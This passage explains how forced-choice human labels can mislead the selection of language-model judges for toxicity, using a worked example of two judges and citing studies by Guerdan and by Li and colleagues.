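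Forcing raters to choose one answer hides how they resolve their doubts. Suppose 30% of raters call a comment toxic. Every rater may be certain, or 60% may find both answers reasonable and half of those pick "toxic". A filter that removes comments when at least half of raters consider "toxic" a reasonable answer should keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second, but the forced answers are the same in both.

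The choice of judge can go wrong if people and judges label unclear cases differently. Suppose 60 of 100 comments have a clear answer and 40 could reasonably go either way. Raters who have to choose call all 40 "not toxic". Judge V calls all 40 "toxic" and gets every clear comment right. Judge W calls all 40 "not toxic" and gets 15 of the clear ones wrong.

| | Judge V | Judge W |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the raters' forced answer | 60% | **85%** |
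| Gives an answer that raters consider reasonable | **100%** | 85% |
| Makes the right decision for a filter that removes anything arguably toxic | **100%** | 45% |

A developer who used forced answers would keep W, which makes more mistakes on the clear comments and is much worse for this filter. If the policy were to remove only clearly toxic comments, W would be the better choice, with 85% of decisions right compared with 60%. So the developer has to decide what the judge is for before choosing one.

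Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models as judges of toxicity. The judge they chose with the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they chose when they accounted for multiple reasonable answers. That figure comes from one data set, so the typical loss may be smaller.

Raters can avoid the problem by marking every answer they consider reasonable, or by choosing "maybe" when both answers are reasonable. Keeping the full spread of raters' answers also preserves information that a single label loses. In an example from Li and colleagues, who compared 32 judges with human raters, people split 60%, 30% and 10% among three answers. Scoring against the most common answer treats the other two as equally wrong.

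Labelling only disputed items makes this more important, because judges are likely to disagree where the answer is unclear. V and W disagree on the 40 ambiguous comments and the 15 that W gets wrong. Forced labels favour W in 40 of these 55 disputes. If raters can mark both answers as reasonable, those 40 count for neither judge, and V wins the remaining 15.
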